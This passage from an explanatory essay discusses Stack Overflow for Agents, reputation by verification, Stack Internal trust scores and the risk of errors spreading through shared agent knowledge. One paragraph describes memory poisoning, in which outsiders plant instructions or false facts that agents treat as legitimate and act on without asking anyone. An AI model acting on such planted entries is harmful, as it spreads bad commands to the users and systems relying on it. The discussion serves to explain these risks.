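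Stack Overflow for Agents is intended for a wider public. When Stack Overflow (2026) announced the beta in June, it gave a reason much like the one behind the 2022 ban, that plausible answers have become easy to generate but not to verify. An agent that solves a new problem drafts a post and is instructed to show it to its owner before publishing. Other agents and developers then report whether the solution worked, what they had to change and under what conditions. These reports could keep the code together with its version number, which is missing from Answer A.

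Reputation there comes from verifying posts, not writing them. On the main site, someone who corrects an answer in a comment earns nothing, so this is a real improvement. But an owner might earn points by having an agent confirm posts that it has barely tested. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) reports two safeguards: the platform ties each agent to its owner's account, and an automated check looks for errors in the code before a post reaches a human moderator. Neither guarantees that the owner knows the subject. (The agent shown in the announcement belongs to the company's chief executive, whose reputation was 101, too low to downvote on the main site under the normal rules.)

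Some members are skeptical for other reasons. goncalovelosa mentions a link whose title claims that the company's own terms of service ban AI agents from the platform. It got only four upvotes, so it doesn't show how common this view is.

Attackers could also try to plant false entries. Microsoft (2026) uses the term "memory poisoning" for cases where an outsider inserts instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory and the assistant treats them as legitimate. In a shared store, the same entry could reach thousands of agents that run commands without asking anyone. Stack Overflow warns that one bad "Blueprint", its name for a reusable design, can mislead every agent that builds that kind of system.

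Honest mistakes can spread in the same way. Dolezal checked pages that Dosu had saved from earlier sessions and found some with incorrect file paths and one with a claim that its citation didn't support. Agents that only read such a page and agree add little evidence, especially if they all run the same model. A confirmation is much stronger evidence if it includes the command the agent ran, the version and the result.

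Companies can have people check the entries that matter most. Stack Internal, Stack Overflow's product for private company knowledge, now gives each entry a trust score based on factors including its source, its age and whether people have confirmed it, according to *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. If an agent needs help, the system finds a suitable expert and messages them through Slack or Microsoft Teams. An old entry then has someone responsible for it, unlike Answer A.

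But Stack Internal can also import workplace chats. Stephanie Walter, an analyst quoted in the same article, warns that these can contain guesses, errors and sensitive information, so companies have to decide what to keep, who checks it and when it goes out of date. Aditya Ranjan, a data engineer at the grocery chain H-E-B, points out that badly set permissions could expose confidential material. Keeping the store inside the company limits such leaks, but then other people who use the same library can't see the corrections.

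For open-source software, Cornelißen recommends the simpler approach of asking in the project's own public forum. If someone had posted the warning about version 3 there, it would have had a date and an author, and the library's maintainers could have replied to it, changed the documentation or fixed the function.
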